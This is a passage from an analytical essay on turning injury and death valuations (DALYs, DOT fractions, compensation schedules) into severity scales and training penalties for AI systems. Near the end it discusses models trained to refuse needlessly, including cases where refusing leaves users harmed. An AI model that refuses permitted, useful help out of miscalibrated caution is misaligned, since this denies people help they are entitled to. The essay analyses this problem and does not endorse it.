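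Esposito and Hassoun propose a different measure, which gives each year one point for being alive and up to one more for health. In their example of the stroke and the heart attack, saving the disabled patient's life scores 20 and preventing the healthy patient's disability scores 14, which reverses the order under DALYs averted. When both patients have heart attacks, each rescue scores 20.

However, the two patients tie only if death removes just the point for being alive. If it also removes the points for health, saving the healthy patient scores 2 a year and saving the disabled patient scores 1.4, so the disabled patient's life again counts for less. The equality is therefore a moral rule that the designers added. That seems the right way to get it, since a survey of people's health can't establish that their lives count equally.

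Oddly, the rule gives a score of 1.2 a year for saving somebody with a disability weight of 0.2 and also curing the disability, but 1 for saving somebody who was healthy all along, although both patients end up alive and in full health. The scores therefore no longer depend only on how healthy everyone is at the end, though one can defend the higher score by saying that the disabled patient received two benefits.

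### Limits in American law

US law restricts some uses of these measures. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for recommending care. The ban extends to any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". Medicare, the federal health programme for older and some disabled people, may not use such a threshold to decide what it covers or how much it pays. The Act doesn't stop researchers from calculating QALYs.

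In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services added a wider rule, 45 CFR 84.57, under the Rehabilitation Act, the main law against disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. Organisations that receive the department's money may not deny disabled people a service, or give them an unequal opportunity to receive it, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. The rule separates the two claims well because it restricts discounts on extending life but still lets organisations count a disability as something worth preventing.

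The rule took effect in July 2024. That September, Texas and 16 other states challenged the wider set of regulations in court, mainly over gender dysphoria and care in the community. In December 2025, the department proposed changing how the regulations treat gender dysphoria. Section 84.57 was still in force at the start of 2026. A hospital that takes federal money and uses an AI tool to ration treatment would probably have to comply, but an incident database probably would not, since it doesn't decide who gets care.

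### Keeping the discount out of an AI harm scale

A developer who wants to count disabilities as harms without discounting disabled people's lives has to treat deaths and injuries differently. For deaths, the simplest rule is to assign the same number of lost years to every victim of the same age. The GBD study's standard life table does this by using the longest life expectancy recorded in any country at each age. A more realistic table could reintroduce the discount. Some disabilities shorten life, so a developer who used a disabled victim's own life expectancy would record a smaller loss.

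The developer should measure an injury as the change from the victim's own prior health, and should not automatically give a new injury less weight because the victim already had another. If an existing impairment clearly makes the new injury more or less severe, a reviewer could adjust the score and record why. This takes more work than applying a formula. Incident reports often won't include enough about the victim's earlier health, and in those cases the full weight is the safer default.

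The developer must also apply the same rule when deciding which fault to fix. Suppose one fault would kill a user who has a treated spinal cord injury at the neck and 30 years left to live, and another would leave a healthy user with a severe brain injury for 30 years. With the 2013 weights, preventing the death averts 30 × (1 − 0.589) = 12.3 DALYs and preventing the brain injury averts 30 × 0.637 = 19.1, so a developer who ranked faults by DALYs averted would fix the brain injury fault first. If the death counts as 30 lost years, as it would for anyone else of that age, the developer would fix the fatal fault first.

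## What happens when severity levels are set from these values?

A developer who accepts those rules still has to choose which numbers to use. The table below compares five injuries on four measures. The sign ≈ marks an approximate value, taken from a neighbouring entry or calculated, because the measure has no entry for that exact injury.

| Injury | Federal schedule (weeks) | Whole-person rating | 2013 disability weight (treated / untreated) | DOT fraction of a death |
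|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost arm | 312 | 60% | 0.039 / 0.118 | 0.105 |
| Lost leg | 288 | 40% | 0.039 / 0.173 | ≈ 0.266 |
| Deafness in both ears | 200 | ≈ 35% | 0.215 | – |
| Paraplegia | ≈ 576 | ≈ 64% | 0.296 / 0.623 | ≈ 0.593 |
| Broken wrist that stays stiff | ≈ 10–52 | 2–10% | ≈ 0.043 (untreated) | ≈ 0.047 |

The federal schedule doesn't list paraplegia, so the 576 weeks are twice the 288 for one leg. A paralysed worker might well get more. The law for dock and harbour workers sets the same number of weeks for each limb, and according to PolicyRisk it presumes that a worker who has lost both feet is permanently and totally disabled. The 64% combines the loss of two legs using the formula in the American Medical Association's *Guides*, 0.40 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.40), and leaves out problems such as incontinence. For deafness, the conversion in Medical Algorithms' *AMA criteria for impairment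 associated with binaural hearing loss* counts each percentage point of hearing loss as about 0.35 of a point of whole-person impairment.

Doctors rate a broken wrist by how much movement it has lost. Bradford & Barthel (2026), a law firm that publishes rating estimates, rates a wrist that has lost a tenth of its movement at 2% of the whole person and one that has lost half at 10%. Since a whole arm rates 60%, those are about 3% and 17% of an arm, or 10 and 52 weeks of compensation. The ratings follow the fifth edition of the *Guides*, but the federal scheme uses the sixth, so a federal doctor could rate the same wrist differently. The disability weight is for a broken forearm.

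The DOT fractions depend on each injury's AIS grade. *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis*, guidance from the US aviation regulator (FAA), lists an amputated arm at grade 3, a crushed leg at grade 4 and a severed spinal cord at grade 5. It doesn't list a broken wrist or deafness. A broken wrist looks most like its grade 2 examples. The grades mainly reflect the threat to life, and deafness poses very little.

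All the measures rank paraplegia highest, and they rank the wrist lowest when untreated injuries are compared with each other. The order in between depends on the measure. The federal schedule ranks the arm above the leg and the leg above deafness, while the disability weights for untreated injuries give the opposite order. DOT ranks the leg above the arm. The Illinois Workers' Compensation Commission's schedule has the same order as the federal one, but with different gaps. From February 2006, it lists 270 weeks for an arm amputated above the elbow, 242 for a leg amputated above the knee and 215 for deafness. The arm is worth 26% more than deafness in Illinois and 56% more in the federal schedule.

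The distances between injuries differ most at the severe end. Paraplegia is 1.8 times as bad as a lost arm by weeks of compensation, only slightly worse by whole-person rating, and more than five times as bad by disability weight or DOT fraction. This is partly because a lost arm already scores 60 out of 100 in a whole-person rating, which leaves little room for anything worse, while an untreated arm amputation is only 12% of the way up the range of disability weights.

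Disability weights and DOT fractions give similar values for paraplegia, but they can differ widely for an injury that heals. A forearm fracture that heals in eight weeks amounts to 0.0043 DALYs. If the patient has 40 years left to live, the DOT fraction for grade 2 implies a loss of 0.047 × 40 = 1.9 healthy years, more than 400 times as much. That fraction is an average for all grade 2 injuries, including some with permanent effects, so it suits a regulator who expects thousands of mixed injuries better than a reviewer rating a single broken wrist.

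### The Delphi table at DOT's prices

The severity table from the Delphi study sets financial losses beside injuries and deaths, so DOT's values can test whether its columns match. Preventing one grade 3 injury, such as a lost arm, is worth about $1.49 million. The table puts non-fatal injuries no higher than level 2, but a financial loss of $1.49 million is over that level's $1 million ceiling and rates 3. Preventing eight deaths is worth

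8 × $14.2 million = $113.6 million,

which passes the $100 million ceiling of financial level 3, although physical level 3 extends to 99 deaths. The columns don't match at the bottom either. A grade 1 injury, at $42,600, is over the $10,000 limit for level 1, the level that holds minor injuries.

The mismatch is largest at level 5, the highest, which begins at a million deaths or $100 billion. That works out to $100,000 a death, less than a hundredth of DOT's figure. The thresholds for levels 3 and 4 both work out to $1 million a death. To match DOT's figure throughout, the financial thresholds would have to be $14.2 million for level 3, $1.42 billion for level 4 and $14.2 trillion for level 5.

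The Delphi team did not offer the table as an exchange rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asks how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression and leaves the question open. There are also good reasons not to expect a match with DOT. The VSL measures what people would pay to avoid small risks, whereas a financial loss may fall on a large company that can easily bear it. Fraud also moves money from one person to another without destroying it. But these reasons don't explain why the implied value of a death falls by a factor of ten between levels 4 and 5, and no single value per death would make all three boundaries agree.

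This matters because the instructions told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. At DOT's prices, $100 billion equals about 7,000 deaths. A risk can therefore count as catastrophic because of its financial damage, even if that damage is worth less than 1% of the physical harm required for the same level. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if nobody takes further precautions. Each expert gave one set of percentages per risk, so the results don't separate the chance due to deaths from the chance due to financial loss. The team warns that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

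*Unmitigated?* (2026), a companion study, used the ratings to examine whether the world's largest companies acknowledge the AI risks that the Delphi experts considered most likely to cause severe or catastrophic harm. It found no relationship. With the ratings that assume pragmatic precautions, the rank correlation was −0.26, with an uncertainty interval from −0.65 to 0.20. The comparison uses only the order of the risks, but a different financial column could change that order by lowering the ratings of risks that mainly cause financial losses, and it is hard to say whether the companies would then look better or worse.

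### What two state laws imply

American legislators have also set thresholds for AI harm in both casualties and dollars. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds, but the amended bill from the New York State Senate sets its start date at January 1, 2027.

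Dividing one threshold by the other gives

$1 billion / 50 = $20 million per person.

Earlier versions of both laws implied half as much money per person. The California State Assembly described a draft of SB 53 with thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported thresholds of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion, for New York. Both legislatures later reduced the number of people to 50 and kept the $1 billion threshold.

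| Thresholds | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi table, start of level 3 | 1 death | $1 million | $1 million |
| Delphi table, start of level 4 | 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
| Delphi table, start of level 5 | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| State laws, earlier versions | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| State laws, final versions | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
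| DOT's VSL, for comparison | 1 death | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |

The state laws' thresholds are fairly close to DOT's values for deaths, but not for injuries. At DOT's values, it would take 71 deaths or 671 grade 3 injuries to reach $1 billion. The laws count a serious injury the same as a death, and neither includes "serious injury" in its list of definitions. If the term means a grade 3 injury, 51 victims are enough to pass the threshold, although DOT would value preventing their injuries at only $76 million.

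That may be reasonable, because these thresholds determine which risks a developer has to plan for, and a legislature may want companies to plan for injuries to people before equally costly damage to property. The laws also cover only certain causes, such as help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks carried out without human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gave bad advice about infected wounds would fall outside the definition even if a thousand users lost a hand. So the figure of $20 million per person is a by-product of two round numbers, and it would be unwise to base a severity scale on it.

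### An injury that outweighs a death

The Delphi table ranks any death above any injury, and so does DOT, since even a critical injury counts as 0.593 of a death. DALYs can reverse that order. Suppose a 35-year-old has a spinal cord injury below the neck, gets treatment and lives another 45 years. Suppose also that an 80-year-old dies who would otherwise have lived another ten. With the 2013 weight, the losses are

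injury: 45 × 0.296 = 13.3 DALYs

death: 10 DALYs.

The injury rates 2 in the Delphi table and the death rates 3, although the injury causes more health loss. If the injury also shortened the younger person's life by ten years, its total would rise to 35 × 0.296 + 10 = 20.4 DALYs.

A developer who ranks harms by DALYs would therefore sometimes prioritize preventing a paralysis over preventing a death, and many people would reject that. The ranking doesn't imply that the younger person would be better off dead, because by the same disability weight they keep the equivalent of nearly 32 healthy years.

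The result is also sensitive to the disability weight. Salomon and colleagues give the weight an uncertainty interval of 0.198 to 0.414, so the injury could be anywhere from 8.9 to 18.6 DALYs. The 2010 weight was 0.047, based on a description that omitted incontinence. With that weight, the injury comes to 2.1 DALYs and the death is clearly worse.

A developer who objects to giving old people's deaths less weight could count every death as the same number of DALYs, say 40. A death at any age would then outweigh one spinal injury, but four such injuries, totaling 53 DALYs, would still outweigh one death. The Delphi table would rate the four injuries below the death.

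### A five-level scale built from DALYs

A developer needs only a first boundary and a multiplier for the later ones to convert each incident's total DALYs into a severity level. If the first boundary is 0.1 DALYs and each later boundary is ten times the previous one, level 1 covers anything below 0.1 DALYs, level 2 runs from 0.1 to 1, level 3 from 1 to 10, level 4 from 10 to 100, and level 5 covers everything above 100.

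The next table uses four sets of values to apply this scale to cases with one victim who has 40 years left to live. Each cell gives the DALYs and then the level. Each DOT figure is the fraction for the injury's grade multiplied by 40. The DOT figures for the wrist, leg and spinal injury are approximate matches, as before, and the thumb figure relies on the FAA's listing of finger amputations at grade 2. A dash means no matching value has come up so far.

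| Harm | GBD 2013 | GBD 2010 | Japan | DOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist, healed in eight weeks | 0.004 (1) | – | – | 1.9 (3) |
| Lost thumb | 0.4 (2) | – | 3.7 (3) | 1.9 (3) |
| Lost arm, treated | 1.6 (3) | 5.2 (3) | 5.8 (3) | 4.2 (3) |
| Lost leg, untreated | 6.9 (3) | – | 9.3 (3) | 10.6 (4) |
| Blindness | 7.5 (3) | 7.8 (3) | 17.1 (4) | – |
| Complete hearing loss | 8.6 (3) | 1.3 (3) | 12.0 (4) | – |
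| Spinal injury below the neck, treated | 11.8 (4) | 1.9 (3) | – | 23.7 (4) |
| Death | 40 (4) | 40 (4) | 40 (4) | 40 (4) |

Compared with the 2013 weights, the 2010 weights move the spinal injury down a level. The Japanese weights move the thumb, blindness and hearing loss up a level, and DOT's fractions do the same to the thumb and the leg. The healed wrist is the only injury that moves two levels, because its value is an average for a whole grade and this case is unusually mild. The lost arm stays at level 3 throughout, even though its highest value is almost four times its lowest.

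Whether an injury changes level depends partly on luck. The weight for complete hearing loss rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2013, yet it stayed within level 3. DOT's figure for the leg is only about one and a half times the 2013 figure, but a boundary lies between them. If injuries are spread evenly across a level on a logarithmic scale, and two sets of weights differ by a factor r that is smaller than the factor k between boundaries, the share of injuries that change level is

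log r / log k.

A twofold disagreement would therefore move about 30% of injuries to a different level on this scale. It would move 63% if the boundaries were three times apart, and 15% if they were a hundred times apart. Wider levels make the ratings less sensitive to doubtful weights, but they also hide real differences. Level 4 contains both the spinal injury and the death, and two deaths would still be level 4.

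The developer also has to choose where the boundaries start, and the weights don't determine that choice. If the first boundary were 0.3 DALYs instead of 0.1, the death would stay at level 4 and the spinal injury would fall to level 3. Somebody who thinks a death should always rank above a survivable injury might prefer the higher boundary. But the treated arm would fall to level 2 with the 2013 weights and stay at level 3 with the other three sets. A developer can at least check for such differences by rating the same incidents with several sets of weights and publishing the incidents whose level changes. Spicer and Miller (2010), whose work supplied DOT's fractions, similarly recalculated their losses with lower and higher estimates of how bad each kind of impairment is.

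A five-level scale that covers everything from a lost thumb to a global disaster has to be very coarse. A million deaths, at 40 years lost each, come to 40 million DALYs, which would be level 10 if the tenfold steps continued. If level 2 started at 0.1 DALYs and level 5 at a million deaths, each boundary would have to be about 740 times the previous one. With the 2013 weights, one lost thumb and a hundred lost thumbs could then fall in the same level. For most developers, it would make more sense to add levels or to use separate scales for product faults and disasters.

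On the tenfold scale, the user's lost hand and the thousand week-long illnesses are both level 3, whether the developer uses the 2013, 2010 or Japanese weights. The levels stay the same because the scale is too coarse to show which harm is worse. To decide which fault to fix first, the developer would have to go back to the totals, and the total for the illnesses depends on adding up a thousand small harms.

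### Do small harms add up to a grave one?

An incident database will contain a thousand level 1 incidents if each of the thousand people reports their illness separately, but only one level 3 incident if an editor recognises that the same advice caused them all. The health loss is the same in both cases, so how people group reports can affect the recorded severity more than the weights do.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found this problem in current reporting rules. They designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried it on ten cases. One was the use of the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. They thought a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while the whole pattern was severe or worse. SB 53 refers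 to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding such cases together. The European Union's rules for financial firms require them to combine computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues adopted the same approach, with a limit on the time between incidents.

Adding up harms of one type does not settle how to combine different types. When Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's numerical descriptions to the image case, it reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine them. The state laws have a similar gap. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither threshold, because each requires more than that.

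Some philosophers deny that small harms can add up to a grave one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with his. When harms are added up in DALYs, however, enough small ones always outweigh a grave one. At 0.0036 DALYs each, about 11,000 week-long illnesses equal the death of somebody with 40 years left to live, and 12,000 count as worse.

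The case for adding up harms across people looks stronger before anyone is hurt. Suppose 50 million people use a chatbot with two faults. One gives every user a 1-in-1,000 chance of a week of moderate diarrhoea, and the other gives every user a 1-in-50-million chance of death. On average, each user loses about two minutes of healthy life to the illness fault and about 25 seconds to the fatal one. Users who cared only about their own health would all want the developer to fix the illness fault first. A developer who held that no number of illnesses could outweigh a death would fix the fatal fault first, against the interests of every user at the time of the decision.

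A follower of Scanlon can reply that somebody will die, and will have lost far more than anyone who was ill for a week. The two sides then disagree about whether to judge the choice by the risks people faced or by what happened to them. Developers usually have to decide while the harm is still a risk, which favours adding up harms across people. But this argument for adding works only if everyone faces roughly the same risks. If the fatal fault threatened only users with a severe allergy, they could reasonably object to a calculation that put other people's stomach upsets first.

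The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has defended a compromise in which smaller harms count against a larger one only if they are serious enough in comparison with it. On the five-level scale, a developer could count only harms that are at most one level below the worst. Lost thumbs would then count against a lost arm, but weeks of illness would not. This fits many people's intuitions, but a slight change in one weight could move an injury across a level boundary and so decide whether a thousand people's injuries count in full or not at all.

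Large totals of small harms also call for caution because the mildest weights are the least certain in relative terms. Salomon and colleagues give mildly impaired distance vision a weight of 0.003, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.007. If a million people had it for a year, the loss could be anywhere from 1,000 to 7,000 DALYs. By contrast, the upper end of the interval for an untreated spinal injury at the neck is only 1.6 times the lower end.

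Adding can go wrong even for a single victim. DOT's usual method counts only a person's worst injury, but the FAA recommends adding the values of all the person's injuries where the data allow. Two critical injuries to one passenger would then count as 2 × 0.593 = 1.19 deaths, so surviving the crash would be rated worse than dying in it. The formula that the GBD study uses to combine disability weights would give 0.83. That formula has its own problem with people who were already disabled, but it keeps a survivor's total below that of a death when one accident causes both injuries.

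A database can record both the total loss from each incident and the worst loss to any one person, so it doesn't have to settle the whole dispute. The thousand illnesses would be level 3 in total and level 1 for the worst-affected person, and the lost hand would be level 3 for both. Somebody who agrees with Scanlon could sort the incidents by the worst individual loss, and somebody who wants to prevent the most ill health could sort them by the total.

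## Could these values set penalties for an AI system's choices?

Readers of an incident database can choose for themselves how to add up harms, but a developer has to choose before training a model. Training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that get higher scores. If the score includes a penalty for harm, somebody has to decide how much worse a lost hand is than a graze, and how much helpfulness the model should give up to avoid either.

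### How severity enters training now

One widely used dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), does grade severity. It contains 265,000 pairs of questions and answers with safety labels, and the unsafe ones are graded minor, moderate or severe. A minor harm is brief, and the person recovers without outside help. A moderate harm usually breaks the law, and may badly hurt individuals or do limited damage to groups. A severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time and takes national or international resources to deal with. The researchers drew on film and video game ratings, emergency management and an AI company's safety policy, but not on injury tables. By their definitions, the chatbot user's lost hand is a moderate harm, and a single death probably is too.

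The three severity levels don't directly affect the penalty. Ji and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The cost model learns which of two answers people thought more harmful, and whether each answer is harmful at all. Its scores followed people's safety grades fairly well, so they partly reflect the order of the levels. The researchers used the severity labels to train a moderation filter, which was 85% accurate overall but found only 47% of the minor harms and 64% of the severe ones.

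The two models feed into a method called Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes as maximising helpfulness within a harmlessness budget. In effect, the software maximises

helpfulness − λ × cost,

and raises λ while the average cost is over the limit. The developer sets the limit, and training finds the exchange rate between harm and helpfulness. Multiplying every cost and the limit by ten would leave the best policy unchanged, so a developer who borrowed injury values for the costs would need only their ratios. But a limit on the average can let a rare, grave harm through if the other answers are safe enough. Harmless answers have negative costs in this model, which makes the problem worse because they can cancel out harmful ones.

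Other developers set the points by hand. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives −1 for an unsafe answer, 1.25 for a safe one and 2.5 for one that is both safe and friendly. The penalty is the same for encouraging suicide as for hate speech, and friendliness adds 1.25 points, more than half the 2.25-point difference between an unsafe answer and a safe one. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives up to 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt and deducts 0.4 for each faulty attempt to look up a safety rule. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) grades how fully an answer complies with a harmful request on a five-point scale, so a slur and working malware can both score 5.

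Some methods calculate the weights instead. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores answers against ten safety rules and gives more weight to rules whose scores cluster around a few values, because those rules predicted people's preferences better. That is a sensible way to reduce noise, but a rule against a grave harm that is hard to judge could get less weight than a rule against a trivial harm that is easy to spot. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes how OpenAI fitted weights to examples of ideal and unacceptable answers. Those weights teach the model what a good refusal looks like, but they don't measure how badly anyone might get hurt.

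Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues come closer to using severity in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026). Their reward model takes a written safety policy as input along with the answer, so a company can change its rules without retraining the model. To train it on severity, they had a language model list the types of violation in a category and repeatedly pick the worst one left. They then wrote stricter and more lenient versions of each policy, and kept a pair only if a statistical test suggested that the stricter version caught at least 95% of what the lenient one did. They checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85.

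The model learns to score the same answer differently under the two policies, and the target margin between the scores is the same for all pairs. It therefore learns the order of the harms, which a language model proposed, but not how far apart they are in severity. A developer could use injury values to set wider margins for harms that are further apart, but only for violations that cause injuries. One type in the violence category, "severed body parts", concerns what an answer describes rather than an injury it causes.

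### Probability times severity

The obvious way to use injury values is the rule that Goodall described for self-driving cars, with severity multiplied by probability and added up over the possible outcomes:

expected penalty = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked gutter, and the model has two equally helpful answers. One is to reach the gutter from an upstairs window with a hook on a pole, which carries a 10% chance of a cut hand. The other is to climb onto the roof, which carries a 1-in-500 chance of a fall that damages the spinal cord. If the developer scores a minor injury as 1 and a severe one as 3, the penalties are

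window: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

roof: 0.002 × 3 = 0.006,

and the model learns to send people onto the roof. DOT's fractions are 0.003 of a death for a minor injury (MAIS 1) and 0.593 for a critical one (MAIS 5), so the critical injury counts about 198 times as much. With that ratio, the penalties are

window: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

roof: 0.002 × 198 = 0.40,

and the model learns to recommend the window.

Any ratio above 50 gives the same result, so DOT's figure could be nearly four times too high without changing the choice. Disability weights make a treated spinal injury about 50,000 times as bad as a cut that heals in two weeks, at 11.8 DALYs over 40 years compared with about 0.0002. Both ratios lead to the same choice. Using severity levels numbered 1, 2 and 3 in this formula also sets a ratio, of at most 3, which is dangerously low in this case.

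*SafetyAnalyst* already uses something close to this formula to judge prompts. A language model lists everyone a helpful answer might affect, what could happen to them, and how likely, serious and immediate each effect would be. The system multiplies the weights for each effect and adds up the results, with benefits counting against harms. Its weights, which were fitted to labelled prompts, look very different from a table of injury values. Unlikely or minor effects got almost no weight. The three higher grades of severity, "significant", "substantial" and "major", got the same weight, and a benefit counted for only 7.59% as much as a harm.

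Under those weights, a 1-in-500 chance of paralysis would not count. That may not matter much for spotting malicious prompts, where the worst outcome is often likely, but it would make the weights a bad way to choose between two pieces of advice about gutters. A developer could easily replace the weights for the four grades with DOT fractions, since both run from 0 to 1. The system would probably then predict the labels less accurately, so the developer would have to decide whether the labels or the injury values were the better test.

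### Cars that weigh injuries

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner for self-driving cars that generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for each road user on each path. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by a harm score from 0 to 1.

The harm score depends mainly on how suddenly the collision would change a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres a second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, their formula gives

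pedestrian: 1,500 / 1,575 × 10 = 9.5 metres a second

car: 75 / 1,575 × 10 = 0.5 metres a second.

The researchers used American crash records to convert such changes into a harm score, which is the probability of an injury of grade 3 or above (MAIS3+), with separate estimates for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The planner therefore uses a medical injury scale without the values that regulators attach to it. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, and left out age and quality of life. As a result, two collisions with the same chance of a grade 3 injury or worse get the same score even if one is much more likely to kill.

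The planner adds up the risks, but it also penalises unequal risks and the worst possible harm to anybody, however unlikely, and gives somewhat less weight to risks that people bring on themselves. Before doing this, it rules out every path above a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no other path. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, it exposed its own passengers to about as much risk as a selfish planner did, and exposed other road users to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. However, the total harm to other road users from the accidents that occurred was similar under both planners. There were few accidents, so this result may be partly chance.

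The simulations gave every principle equal weight, and the researchers left the real weights and the maximum risk for society to decide. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a newer planner that can switch between minimising the risk to its own car and minimising the risk from other road users' points of view. Crash data can be used to score harm, but they can't determine how much each person's risk should count.

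Carmakers also use injury grades, for the more modest purpose of deciding how rigorous their engineering must be. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has four severity classes, S0 to S3, defined using the Abbreviated Injury Scale, according to the consultancy Kugler Maag. Engineers combine the severity class with how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The result is a level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous engineering. In an example from Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a fault gets level B if it could cause life-threatening injuries (S3) in a fairly common situation (E3) that drivers can normally control (C2).

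The standard determines how carefully engineers must build the brakes, but it doesn't govern the car's choices on the road. An AI developer could similarly use injury grades to decide how much testing a medical feature needs before release. That would require only a rough ranking of injuries by severity, so most disputes about ratios wouldn't matter.

### A skin cancer model with expert-set penalties

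In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether unequal penalties improve a model's decisions. They trained a model in the usual way on 10,015 images of seven skin conditions. It was right 77.8% of the time on average but caught only 61.4% of melanomas, the deadliest of the cancers. They then had dermatologists write a table of rewards and penalties for each combination of true condition and diagnosis, with a heavy penalty for missing a melanoma, and used the table to train a second model.

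The second model caught 79.5% of melanomas, and its average accuracy was 79.2%, slightly higher than the first model's. In a test, 89 dermatologists caught 62.4% of the melanomas working alone, 69.4% with the first model's help and 83.9% with the second's. They chose the best treatment for 57.4% of patients working alone, 61.7% with the first model and 65.3% with the second.

So penalties based on severity can change what a model does, for the better, even when the numbers come from experts' judgment. But reinforcement learning wasn't always the best way to apply them. A developer can also leave the original model alone and change the probability at which it recommends action. If missing a cancer is M times as bad as removing a harmless mole, removal is the better choice when the probability of cancer is above

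1 / (1 + M),

which is 10% if M is 9. In a test with several treatments, the original model with its simplest decision rule mismanaged 21.8% of the lesions that needed treatment. The reinforcement learning model mismanaged 13.4%, and the original model with thresholds set by experts only 5.2%.

The order reversed when the researchers simulated the monitoring of patients with many moles. Of 55 early melanomas, the reinforcement learning model would have removed 34 and the threshold model 14. The reinforcement learning model would also have led to more surgery, with 23 of the 524 patients losing more than three harmless moles, compared with 13 under the threshold model, and it would have kept 3,045 harmless moles under observation. Whether the earlier removal of melanomas justifies this depends on how much patients mind surgery and repeated check-ups, but the penalties reflected only doctors'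 preferences. Disability weights could add the public's view of some of these outcomes, but they would not cover the anxiety of waiting for a result.

### When nobody knows the probability

A car's planner can calculate the chance of a collision from speeds and positions, and the skin cancer model learned from images with known diagnoses. A chatbot giving advice about gutters has to guess the chance of a fall, without information on whether the user is a roofer or somebody with poor balance, or whether they will follow the advice. This seems to me the most serious practical objection, because an error in the probability changes the penalty as much as an equal percentage error in the severity. Choosing carefully between DOT fractions and disability weights wouldn't correct it. If the real chance of a bad fall were 1 in 2,500, the roof's penalty would be 0.08 and the roof would be the better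 choice, even with DOT's ratio.

Rough probabilities are still useful when the severities differ greatly. If the model overestimates both risks by the same factor, its choice stays the same. For some medical questions, developers can take probabilities from clinical studies. For everyday advice, they might divide the number of known injuries by the number of similar answers, although they never learn of most injuries. Developers could reasonably start with the medical questions and keep coarse levels for everything else.

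### Large penalties and needless refusals

Training can also make a model refuse too much. Suppose a helpful answer earns one point more than a refusal, and the penalty for a minor injury is one point. With DOT's ratio, the model should refuse whenever the chance of a critical injury is above 1 in 198. With the ratio from disability weights, it should refuse above about 1 in 50,000, which might rule out most advice about ladders. The difference between the two ratios didn't affect the choice between the window and the roof, but it matters a great deal when the model can refuse to answer.

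Jiang and colleagues found that poorly calibrated rewards could push a model towards refusals. In one test, they trained a model to follow a safety policy for language learning. When an ordinary language model supplied the safety reward, the trained model scored 0.93 for safety and 3.04 for helpfulness. When their own reward model supplied it, the trained model scored 0.83 and 4.71. Their reward model restored much of the lost helpfulness but lowered the safety score, so better calibration didn't remove the trade-off.

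Developers can also set penalties badly by assuming that a refusal harms nobody. Suppose 2% of users with an infected wound would lose a hand if the chatbot refused to answer, and 1% would lose one if it gave imperfect advice. If s is the penalty for a lost hand, the expected penalty is 0.02 × s for refusing and 0.01 × s for answering. Answering is better for any positive s, and its advantage grows as s increases. A developer who penalises injuries after answers but not after refusals will get a model that avoids penalties without protecting its users. It is hard to find out what happened to people who got no answer, because they rarely appear in incident reports.

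A model can also give a partial answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. An earlier model, o3, gave full details on igniting a firework material when the question sounded technical, and refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the answer instead of the apparent intent:

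reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A fully compliant answer gets a safety score of 1, a severe breach gets 0, and a minor breach gets a score in between. The model can earn a good reward by giving general information or suggesting a safer alternative. In a controlled comparison, this training made answers safer when a request could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and the remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI also found that the model was more helpful.

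### Errors that training can exploit

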